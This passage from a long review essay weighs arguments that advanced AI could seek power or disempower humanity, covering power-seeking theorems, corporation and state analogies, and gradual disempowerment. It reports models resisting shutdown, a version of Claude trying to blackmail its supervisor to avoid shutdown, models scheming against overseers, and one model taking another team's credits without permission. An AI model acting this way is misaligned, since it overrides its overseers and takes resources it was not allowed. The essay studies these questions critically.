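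In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) think today's language models seem too human to pursue a single goal like counting paperclips forever, partly because they learned by imitating us. This doesn't fully reassure them, since humans also fight wars over scarce resources. They suggest giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that AI has more to gain from peace. In the formula, this would raise U, but it could also raise p, because an AI that had become rich lawfully would have more to spend on a takeover.

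Experiments can test a much milder version of the choice between lawful and unlawful means. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a computer service running despite a budget shortfall. It could ask for an extension or take credits from another team without permission. Each model tried all eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

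The models took a shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Blocking the approved method made the biggest difference, raising the number of forbidden shortcuts from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the budget method was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

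This suggests that some models break rules because it is useful, and that they do so less often when they have a lawful alternative. But even with no approved way to succeed, models obeyed the rule more than four times out of five. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. Taking another team's credits, as plenty of human employees would have done, is far from disempowering humanity.

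### Does training increase power-seeking?

If instrumental convergence is a strong force, we might expect models to seek power more as they become better at achieving goals. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found low rates of power-seeking in seven leading models, from 0% to 5.6% of tasks, but we can't tell from one set of rates whether training is raising or lowering them.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for a trend by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from many stages of its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a test by He and colleagues with 76 written tasks in six categories:

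- evading shutdown
- hacking computers
- making copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- pretending to share people's aims
- deceiving people in other ways

In one task, the model has to make a climate conference a success even though some influential sceptics plan to attend. It also has to answer whether it would take any steps that humans might not immediately notice.

A second model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour in question, and Alparslan and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.5 as showing it. They tested 16 versions of a fairly small Olmo 3 model, covering its training on example answers, its training to favour the better of two answers, and its reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

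| Version | Answers showing the behaviour (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

In a larger Olmo 3 model, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on examples to 22.4% in the final version. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour in either model. Comparing only the first and last versions would have hidden the rise in the middle.

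The exact rates are less reliable. When Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the smaller model's answers, its judgments matched GPT-4o's about 69% of the time on average, and only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of each response. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached the limit before proposing anything, which would make the final rate look too low. The test also measures what a model writes in response to a leading question, and the model may behave differently when it can act.

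The study is some evidence against the simple prediction that more training means more power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about whether models would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. A model has hardly any reason to acquire money or allies when it solves mathematics problems, though it might have plenty if it ran a business for a year.

### Turning an AI off

In experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown. This matters because an obvious answer to worries about AI is that we could turn it off. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the findings support the fairly modest conclusion that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. They don't show that an AI would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. In the most thorough study, the models weren't doing anything harmful,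 and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. Later work found that clearer instructions could eliminate the resistance in several models.

The theoretical argument also has a gap, because although keeping itself running would help an AI with most goals, other goals might matter more to it, including doing as people ask. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but when his owner tells him to drop it, he prefers to obey. He sometimes disobeys, but he won't attack his owner. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop on request, especially if it took the request as a sign that something had gone wrong.

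Dogs are a rather favourable comparison, since people have bred them for thousands of years to live with us. An AI that didn't care what we wanted might learn from a request to stop only that it had to act quickly. Whether it would stop depends largely on how much it cares about people, and we can't learn that from experiments with harmless tasks.

Preventing agents from resisting shutdown can also make them perform worse. Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in simple games not to care how long a game lasts, which removes one reason to avoid shutdown. But a perfectly indifferent agent that could press a button for more time to collect coins would press it only half the time, however many coins it missed. Thorstad thinks we need better evidence about dangerous resistance before deciding whether such losses are worthwhile. Someone who gives the catastrophe Carlsmith describes even a 5%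 chance could reasonably accept quite a large loss while waiting for that evidence.

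## Theorems about power-seeking and the Dreamland example

We can't learn what a far more capable agent would do from experiments with harmless office tasks, so some researchers have approached the question mathematically. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple environments, a perfect planner would keep its options open and avoid shutdown under most of the goals it could have. Several later theorems build on theirs. The implications of these theorems for real AI depend largely on what "most" means.

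### States, rewards and power

Their model resembles a board game for one player. The board has a finite number of squares, called states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines where it goes next. (The model also allows for chance, but the examples below don't need it.) Every state has a reward, a number the agent collects at each step it spends there. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

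The agent may care less about rewards that come later. If the discount rate γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 is worth 4 to the agent when it is one step away, and 2 when it is two steps away. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient. In the limit, it cares only about its long-run average reward, so it ignores any rewards it passes on the way to where it ends up.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives the agent, they consider many different ways of assigning rewards, work out how much a perfect planner could collect from that state under each of them, and take the average:

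$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in state s and the rewards are R, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

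Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

To say what holds for "most" goals, Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states. A claim holds for most shuffles, in their sense, if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the opposite. A bare majority is enough, and so is a tie. Their two main theorems are then roughly these:

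1. Suppose that whatever the agent can do from state B, it can also do from state A once we swap the names of some states. Then A gives the agent at least as much power as B under most shuffles.
2. Suppose that two actions lead to separate parts of the board, which the agent can't reach in any other way, and that the first part contains a copy of the second with some names swapped. Then the first action is at least as likely to be the best choice under most shuffles.

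### Shutdown or the room

In a small example, a patient agent can either shut down, which is one final state, or enter a room with two final states, the left corner and the right corner. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, two give the 3 to shutdown and the other four give it to a corner. If we assign the rewards at random, the agent therefore enters the room two times in three, because the best state is there.

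The proof of the second theorem uses swaps of this kind. If shutdown has the highest reward in an arrangement, swapping its reward with the left corner's gives the left corner the highest reward. Every arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours the room, so at most half of all arrangements favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If we keep the rules but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards, most rewards still make it best for a patient player to avoid a ghost, because a player who stays alive can end up in thousands of other states. They infer that patient agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. However, they say their results do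 not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

It isn't true by definition that agents seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. If the rewards are random, the route to the more powerful state is the best choice only one time in three, because for most goals it is a detour.

### Counting sheep

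Thorstad tests the reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has ten final states and the room has two. The best of the twelve then lies in Dreamland ten times in twelve. Dreamland also scores higher than the room on the power formula, since the largest of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 10/11.

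| The agent's options | Final states | Power | Chance that the agent goes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| or the room | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Dreamland | 10 | 10/11 | 5/6 |
| or the room | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we accept this result, the danger is easy to fix. Developers who can't persuade an AI to shut down can offer it Dreamland instead, and most agents will go there and count sheep forever. If the room turns out to have a hundred final states, developers can add a thousand to Dreamland so that most agents still go there.

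One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick. Counting sheep in one way is much like counting them in another, so an agent that doesn't want to shut down won't want to go to Dreamland either. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, and it is surely right. But it means that we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states. If ten dull states are no more attractive than one, the fact that shutdown is only one state is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it. As with random chords, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

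Dreamland does not refute the older, informal argument that an AI would resist shutdown. An AI that wants paperclips can't make any while it is switched off or counting sheep, so it would avoid both. This explanation doesn't rely on a counting argument, but it assumes that the AI wants paperclips more than it wants to do as people ask. The theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

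### From shutdown to disempowerment

Even if agents did tend to avoid shutdown, this would not show that they would disempower humanity. According to Thorstad, resistance to shutdown helps explain why we might fail to stop an AI that was trying to take over, but not why it would try. An agent can also have a great deal of power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, and use it to save the whales. In an earlier and longer paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad points out that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it valued shutdown most.

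Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They say nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about any particular agent by shuffling its rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at less than 3 will shut down, even though most shuffles of its values would make it do something else.

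Thorstad compares this with how he, an ordinary person, would treat an old lady trying to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to shuffle the four values, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. By this reasoning, adding more possible crimes to the list would make him more likely to commit one.

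Perhaps the theorems are about how easily an agent could have turned out differently. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, since a slightly different training process could have given it one of the many sets of values that favour staying on. Thorstad replies that he isn't just lucky to have no wish to rob old ladies. His reply is convincing about humans, because we know a lot about how they usually turn out. We know less about AI, so the example leaves open whether an AI could easily have had worse values, though it does show that we can't find out by counting the alternatives.

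Another objection in the 2024 paper is that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. This objection is weaker, because an agent may understand why people object to something and still not care, like the professor of ethics in Dung's example.

### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we knew nothing about her desires. He assumes her desires are random, in the sense that at first we have the same expectation of how much she likes each possible world, and learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes others.

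If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is just as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. One of them could be acquiring a vast amount of money. With more options or a series of choices, though, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is more likely to choose an action whose consequences are more certain. (This result needs the further assumption that her desires follow a bell curve.)
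- In many situations, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to make a choice that leaves her more choices later.

The second bias comes from counting possible results, as in the example of the room. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will certainly choose the first. There are two possible results if she keeps her desires and one if she changes them. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three, she will keep her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, disputes even this bias, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

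To illustrate the third, Gallow imagines a game in which Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.

But wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow shows that if she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many more choices. Nobody would expect this of a real agent, so the game, like Dreamland, shows how strange random desires are.

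Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. Eliminating humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other people keep giving us new decisions to make. An action can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

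A defender can object that Gallow's single choices leave out the main reason to acquire resources, which is that they will be useful later. He partly addresses this with series of choices, but none of them includes anything much like money, which can help with almost any later plan.

### When is more power always better?

Tarsney does model this. In his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make a wider range of them more likely. If one option lets an agent do everything that another would and more, that option is at least as good for achieving any goal, and an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra power lets the agent improve its position whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose that option.

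The Dreamland example doesn't undermine this result, because the result doesn't treat the agent's options in one place as a relabelled copy of its options somewhere else. Someone in Dreamland can't do what they could have done in the room, so Dreamland isn't just the room with more options. Tarsney thinks that survival usually passes this stricter test, because a living agent can do nothing and so bring about more or less what would have happened if it had died. But this depends on what the agent cares about. An AI that wants to stop when people ask it to can't satisfy that wish by staying on and doing nothing.

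Real choices rarely fit the stricter test, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power correctly predicts, in every case, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, after which the other nine are equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

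An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes will choose the first option, because it can then be sure of avoiding the tenth. An agent that is happy with only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. To predict which option an agent will choose, we need to know whether it is easy or hard to please.

The uncertainty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome it likes. Tarsney says most agents would find this tempting unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well. If future AI systems live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, we may be able to infer little about what they will do from the fact that power is useful.

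One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. It is harder for everyone to have power at once when people or machines want different things and won't give way.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong arguments from instrumental convergence are.

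### Does training shuffle goals?

A defender who uses the shuffling theorems to predict what real AI systems will do has to assume that training distributes goals roughly as the shuffling does. Tarsney says his own argument doesn't show that real AI systems will have random goals. Turner and colleagues admit that some shuffles may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

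Defenders have made the theorems more general. Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent plans perfectly or can see everything around it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider many kinds of agents, including some that choose at random and some that learn from experience. Their results depend on the agent being retargetable, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can turn it towards different outcomes. They speculate that different settings would train different goals into an advanced AI, and that most settings would therefore produce an AI that tends to seek power.

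This is an improvement, because no actual AI plans perfectly. But the conclusion is still about most settings, and developers don't choose settings at random, just as factories don't arrange car parts at random.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the premise more directly. It claims that current methods can produce superintelligent systems with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or control. It compares these systems to drivers who are going to many different places but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The comparison shows fairly how different goals can share a means. But drivers' destinations aren't random, and an AI's goals could also be varied and hard to predict without being anything like a random shuffle.

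Turner now criticizes this work. He thinks the first paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. In his view, rewards during training strengthen some habits of thought and weaken others, and the resulting agent may care about something else. If he is right, shuffling an agent's rewards isn't the same as shuffling its goals. He has said that this mistake about reward led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking, although he still likes the mathematics and thinks the second paper has a better chance of applying to real systems.

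The experiments on o3 complicate his view, because later versions of the model seemed to aim at whatever they predicted their grader would reward. But the experiments don't support the added premise, because they suggest that training selects quite strongly.

A defender could instead assume only that training usually works but produces a more or less random goal when it fails. Suppose that nine times in ten, training gives an AI a goal that lets people shut it down, and the rest of the time it gives the AI a randomly shuffled goal. In the room example, the AI would then avoid shutdown with a probability of 1/10 × 2/3, or about 7%. If training worked only half the time, the probability would be 33%. Even 7% would be a good reason for precautions if the AI were powerful enough to do great harm. But the theorems supply only the 2/3, which depends on how we count the states. We have to study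 training to learn how often it fails.

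## The full risk argument applied to corporations and states

The theorems concern only one part of the case for fearing AI, the claim that an agent would seek power. Grace sets out the whole case and then applies it to corporations. A large corporation also pursues goals, can do things that no individual can, and rarely puts humanity's interests first, yet few people expect one to wipe us out.

### The same argument twice

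Grace's case about AI has three steps:

1. Any superhuman AI system, meaning one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed.
2. Goal-directed superhuman systems will probably want outcomes about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

The corporate version of the argument replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Grace supports each step with several reasons, some of which apply to corporations better than others.

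| Step | Reason given for AI | Does it hold for corporations? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal-directed systems are useful, so people will want them | Yes. Investors want companies that pursue profit. |
| 1 | Training may produce goal-directed systems by accident | Not as stated, since nobody trains a company by gradient descent. But companies that don't make money tend to go bankrupt. |
| 1 | Agents with inconsistent preferences are under pressure to make them consistent | Partly. Companies lose money by contradicting themselves, but many go on doing it. |
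| 2 | Useful goals that aren't disastrous are hard to find | About as well as for AI. Nobody knows how to turn human welfare into a business target. |
| 2 | Disastrous goals that are useful for a while are easy to find | Yes. Grace's own example for AI is maximizing a company's revenue. |
| 2 | Developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they choose | The part about training doesn't hold. But owners often fail to make managers do what they want. |
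| 3 | Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after repeatedly improving itself | Hardly. No company has found a way to make itself rapidly cleverer. |
| 3 | Superhuman AI might gradually take control, because it would be better than people at gaining power | Yes. Large companies are much richer and more influential than most people. |

Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. They would gain by changing their preferences, and this creates the pressure towards consistency.

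Grace says that a couple of pieces don't carry over but don't seem essential. Two of her reasons about corporations still mention machine learning, which doesn't apply to companies. This matters little in step 1, because companies plainly have goals, however they got them. It matters more in step 2, because the main reason to expect an AI to have goals that no human would share is that training might produce them. A company gets its goals from people, nearly all of whom want humanity to survive.

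Grace anticipates answers of this kind. Perhaps companies don't destroy the world because the people in them can rein them in, or because companies aren't clever or coherent enough. She doesn't dispute this, but replies that the argument about AI then needs an added premise about such differences, so that it applies to AI and not to companies.

Her research group, AI Impacts, still treats the question as open. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) lists the example of corporations as a counterargument to a shorter version of the case, and its *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* describes the case as "suggestive but not watertight".

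### What a corporation can't do

Some people think corporations are already superintelligent. The economist Glen Weyl says superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures (*Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette, 2025).

This is true of work that people can divide up. As Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a team of people who voted on each move over the internet.

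A rough calculation shows why extra people help so little with such tasks. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of ideas score between 90 and 110. A company that always chooses the best idea its staff suggest will, on average, get one that scores about 115 from 10 ideas, about 125 from 100, and about 132 from 1,000. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognize the best idea.

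AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence to companies. They come closest to the collective kind, since they can sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

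Arbital lists several ways a superintelligent AI with a goal such as making paperclips would differ from a company. Some of these differences already apply to the AI agents of late 2026, and others are still predictions.

| Difference | Corporations | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can't think faster than their staff | **Already true.** Language models read and write many times faster than people. |
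| Copying | Have to hire and train each new worker | **Already true.** Developers can run thousands of copies of one model. |
| Original ideas | Use only ideas that some manager recognizes as good | **True in some fields.** In 2016 AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that an expert took for a mistake. |
| Coordination | Staff have private interests and misunderstand each other | **Partly true.** Copies of a model have the same training and exchange text quickly, but they still make mistakes. |
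| Self-improvement | Can't redesign their employees' brains | **Partly true.** AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build their successors, but people direct the work. |
| Human staff | Stop working if everyone walks out | **Partly true.** Agents can finish long tasks alone, but people still run the power stations and chip factories. |
| Rivals | Face other companies and governments of equal or greater strength | **Still a prediction.** Several developers have models of similar ability, and no single AI is far ahead of everyone else. |
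| Willingness to kill everyone | Their staff want to live | **Still a prediction.** |

The last row needs a qualification. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite tests in which AI models schemed against their overseers and a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown. These results show that models sometimes act against the people in charge of them, which is very different from having the goal of killing everyone.

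Speed is relevant to the danger because companies react slowly enough for governments to catch up with them. A company can do an enormous amount of work in a year, but when something unexpected happens, its people still have to meet and decide what to do. An AI could do as much work and react in seconds.

The most important difference from AI is probably that corporations and states need human staff. Arbital mentions that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their employees would still object to being turned into paperclips. The law can also punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the profit would go to the shareholders. An AI workforce might not fear prison or want to live in a world with people.

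A company has no clear way to become stronger than the rest of humanity, because it employs only a tiny part of humanity and its employees never fully cooperate. AI has no such obvious limit. If developers keep making AI systems more capable, those systems will eventually be able to overpower us.

But this argument has a parallel too. Weapons have become more powerful for centuries, so by the same reasoning a single soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world. A soldier with a machine gun could have beaten many medieval knights, but nobody expects one soldier to conquer the world today, because everybody else's soldiers have machine guns as well. To avoid the conclusion about the soldier, a defender of the AI risk argument has to add that our defences, including any AI systems on our side, won't keep up with the AI that threatens us.

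Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to ask whether having many AI systems would help. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of having goals that suit us. If there is only one, we have a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, about half will be on our side. If they all bargain instead of fighting, humanity will survive and keep roughly half of the world's resources, which most people would prefer to tossing a coin for everything.

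The paper gives several reasons why this may be too hopeful. The AI systems might fight, the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy us, and making an AI safe might also make it weaker. The model also assumes that the AI systems aren't mostly copies with the same faults.

### Are states a better comparison?

Companies may be a misleading comparison because states restrain them. No government lets a company own nuclear weapons, so we don't know what companies would do with them. The East India Company is a discouraging precedent. Britain let it keep a private army, which grew to about a quarter of a million men, and the company conquered much of India.

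Governments are the most powerful organisations on Earth, and they are much less reassuring than corporations. Several have built nuclear arsenals, and more than once they seem to have come close to using them by mistake or in a crisis. Governments have also starved and murdered millions of their own citizens. But no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

If states are a serious danger to humanity, an argument doesn't prove too much just because it also counts against them. But Grace's three steps imply that the future will very likely be about as bad as an empty universe. Most people who worry about nuclear war don't think anything that bad is very likely, so the argument still proves too much when applied to states, though by less than when applied to companies.

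States also feature in an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that people will build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and favour some humans over others, and that we should expect such systems to come into serious conflict with us. They took this as one reason to think that extremely powerful AI might destroy humanity within the next few thousand years. They counted a lasting loss of control over our future as destruction.

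Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, answers that all this is true of states. They save money in sovereign wealth funds, keep armies when nobody is threatening them, favour their own citizens over foreigners, and often come into conflict with people elsewhere. That doesn't give us much reason to think they will destroy humanity. Svarc says we would want a concrete mechanism, such as a weapon that could do it and the psychology of the people likely to control that weapon.

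Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant only to lower the probability we should assign to AI's goals turning out well, not to prove that AI would destroy us. They add that states keep the peace partly by deterring one another, but we may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than we are. They also think that, over thousands of years, states really might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

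The second point accepts the unwelcome conclusion about states. The first adds a relevant premise, but deterrence is not the only thing that keeps the peace. Australia could easily conquer Tuvalu, and Tuvalu could not retaliate. Australia doesn't do so because it would gain very little, other countries would object, and most Australians would be appalled. An argument that moves from unequal power to destruction must also assume that an AI would lack reasons like these.

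In many historical cases, the stronger side had no such reasons or ignored them. *Precedents for the unprecedented* compares superintelligent AI to the Normans, who took over England's land, law and church and largely shut out the native elite, and to the European powers that divided Africa among themselves. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often strong countries leave weak neighbours alone.

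AI Impacts' list of arguments includes a more hopeful reading of the same history, in which powerful countries have rarely wiped out weaker ones and most colonies eventually became independent. But colonial powers usually needed the people they ruled to grow crops, dig mines and pay taxes. In Tasmania, where British settlers wanted the land and had little use for its inhabitants, violence and disease almost destroyed the Aboriginal population within fifty years.

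### Institutions that no longer need people

Some people accept that the argument about AI applies to large organisations and conclude that we should fear those too. *The other superintelligence* argues that human groups have everything people fear in a future AI, including intelligence, goals and the ability to act on them, and that they are already in control. On this view, no individual can stop a whole country, and even Hitler needed followers to start the Second World War.

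But the need for followers is also a weakness, because followers can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests reasonably well because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

They report that in the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies therefore have to make things that people want, and people can pay because companies need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its people too badly risks a coup or an uprising, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. We rarely notice how much depends on companies and states needing people, because they always have.

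Now suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fear losing a war. Each has a reason to replace people even if nobody wants the overall result. As companies become richer, they can also lobby for laws that make replacement easier. None of this requires an AI to seek power, so the objections to instrumental convergence don't affect the argument.

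In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might live comfortably on welfare or investments but lose any say in where the economy is going. In the more extreme one, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford food, even though the economy is growing quickly.

The best evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. An AI-powered state could be even less answerable, since it might not need the human police that an oil state still needs.

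This evidence is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have the same effect. Norway has a lot of it and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. The comparison with AI therefore gives us a reason to strengthen such institutions early, but not to assume that they will fail.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make things worse, but in real societies people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. New technologies have often provoked movements and countermovements that changed how people used them.

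This is a fair complaint, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they start. Past resistance to automation has a mixed record. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of workers' unrest getting automation permanently banned in a field, and the Luddites failed to keep machines out of England's textile industry. But New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that grew out of worries about automation.

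The objection and the argument may each be right about a different period. Workers have power when they can stop the work, so a strike against replacement might succeed while companies still need most of their staff, but achieve nothing once companies no longer need them.

Gradual disempowerment also changes what we can learn from corporations. Grace asked for a difference between AI and companies, and companies' dependence on people is a good candidate. But a company that replaced its staff with AI would lose that dependence. On this account, AI could be dangerous because it makes our existing institutions more like the AI in Grace's argument.

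### "No worse than a corporation"

Grace's comparison exposes a gap in the three steps, but it doesn't follow that AI is no more dangerous than a company, because several of the differences in the table are already real. Arbital calls that inference a version of the "harmless supernova" fallacy, which is to argue that a supernova is harmless because it resembles smaller explosions that people have survived.

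Arbital also objects to dismissing worries about AI by calling corporations "the real danger". Danger from corporations doesn't make AI any safer, so dismissing those worries requires a separate argument that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely.

Even if AI were no worse than a corporation, that wouldn't be very comforting. According to the World Health Organization, tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, and cigarette companies spent decades denying the danger. Humanity survived because there was a limit to how many people tobacco could kill, and because governments, scientists and juries could eventually act against the companies. We would need a similar limit on the harm AI could do, and a similar ability to act against it.

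*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes trying to create some of them by giving AI agents a corporate form of their own. An agent would hold its money through a legal entity, and courts could seize the assets or dissolve the entity if the agent misbehaved. One worry is that this would help a patient, hostile AI collect resources. The paper answers that such an AI would try to collect them anyway, by less visible means. That is plausible while courts and police are stronger than the AI. But a company obeys a court order partly because its managers don't want to go to prison, and dissolving a legal entity wouldn't stop an AI that could do without one.

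### A survey of 500 people

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), Grace and Nathan Young also report how ordinary Americans reacted to arguments about AI risk and to the objections. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate.

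In some rounds, a few counterarguments appeared under each argument. The main poll, of about 500 people, left them out.

| | Estimate went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments | 7 people | 12 people | 21 people |
| Main poll, without counterarguments | 20% | 65% | 15% |

If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in eighty times. But these 40 people took part in different rounds from the others, so something besides the counterarguments may have affected them. Only a handful of them could have read the objection about corporations, because it accompanied just one of the arguments.

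In the main poll, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was merely that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they found it convincing as an argument about music. People changed their estimates much more often when they used a slider than when they typed a number, perhaps because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

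Someone who hears an argument for the first time together with a decisive objection should usually end up about where they began, since the objection only cancels the argument. But the people shown counterarguments more often ended up less worried than before. That could still be reasonable for some of them, because a few of the counterarguments gave positive grounds for hope, such as the idea that people could make AI systems compete for their trust, as companies compete for customers. The objection about corporations gave no such grounds, since it was only a request to explain why companies aren't an existential risk.

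## Responsibility gaps: autonomous weapons compared with soldiers and ordinary machines

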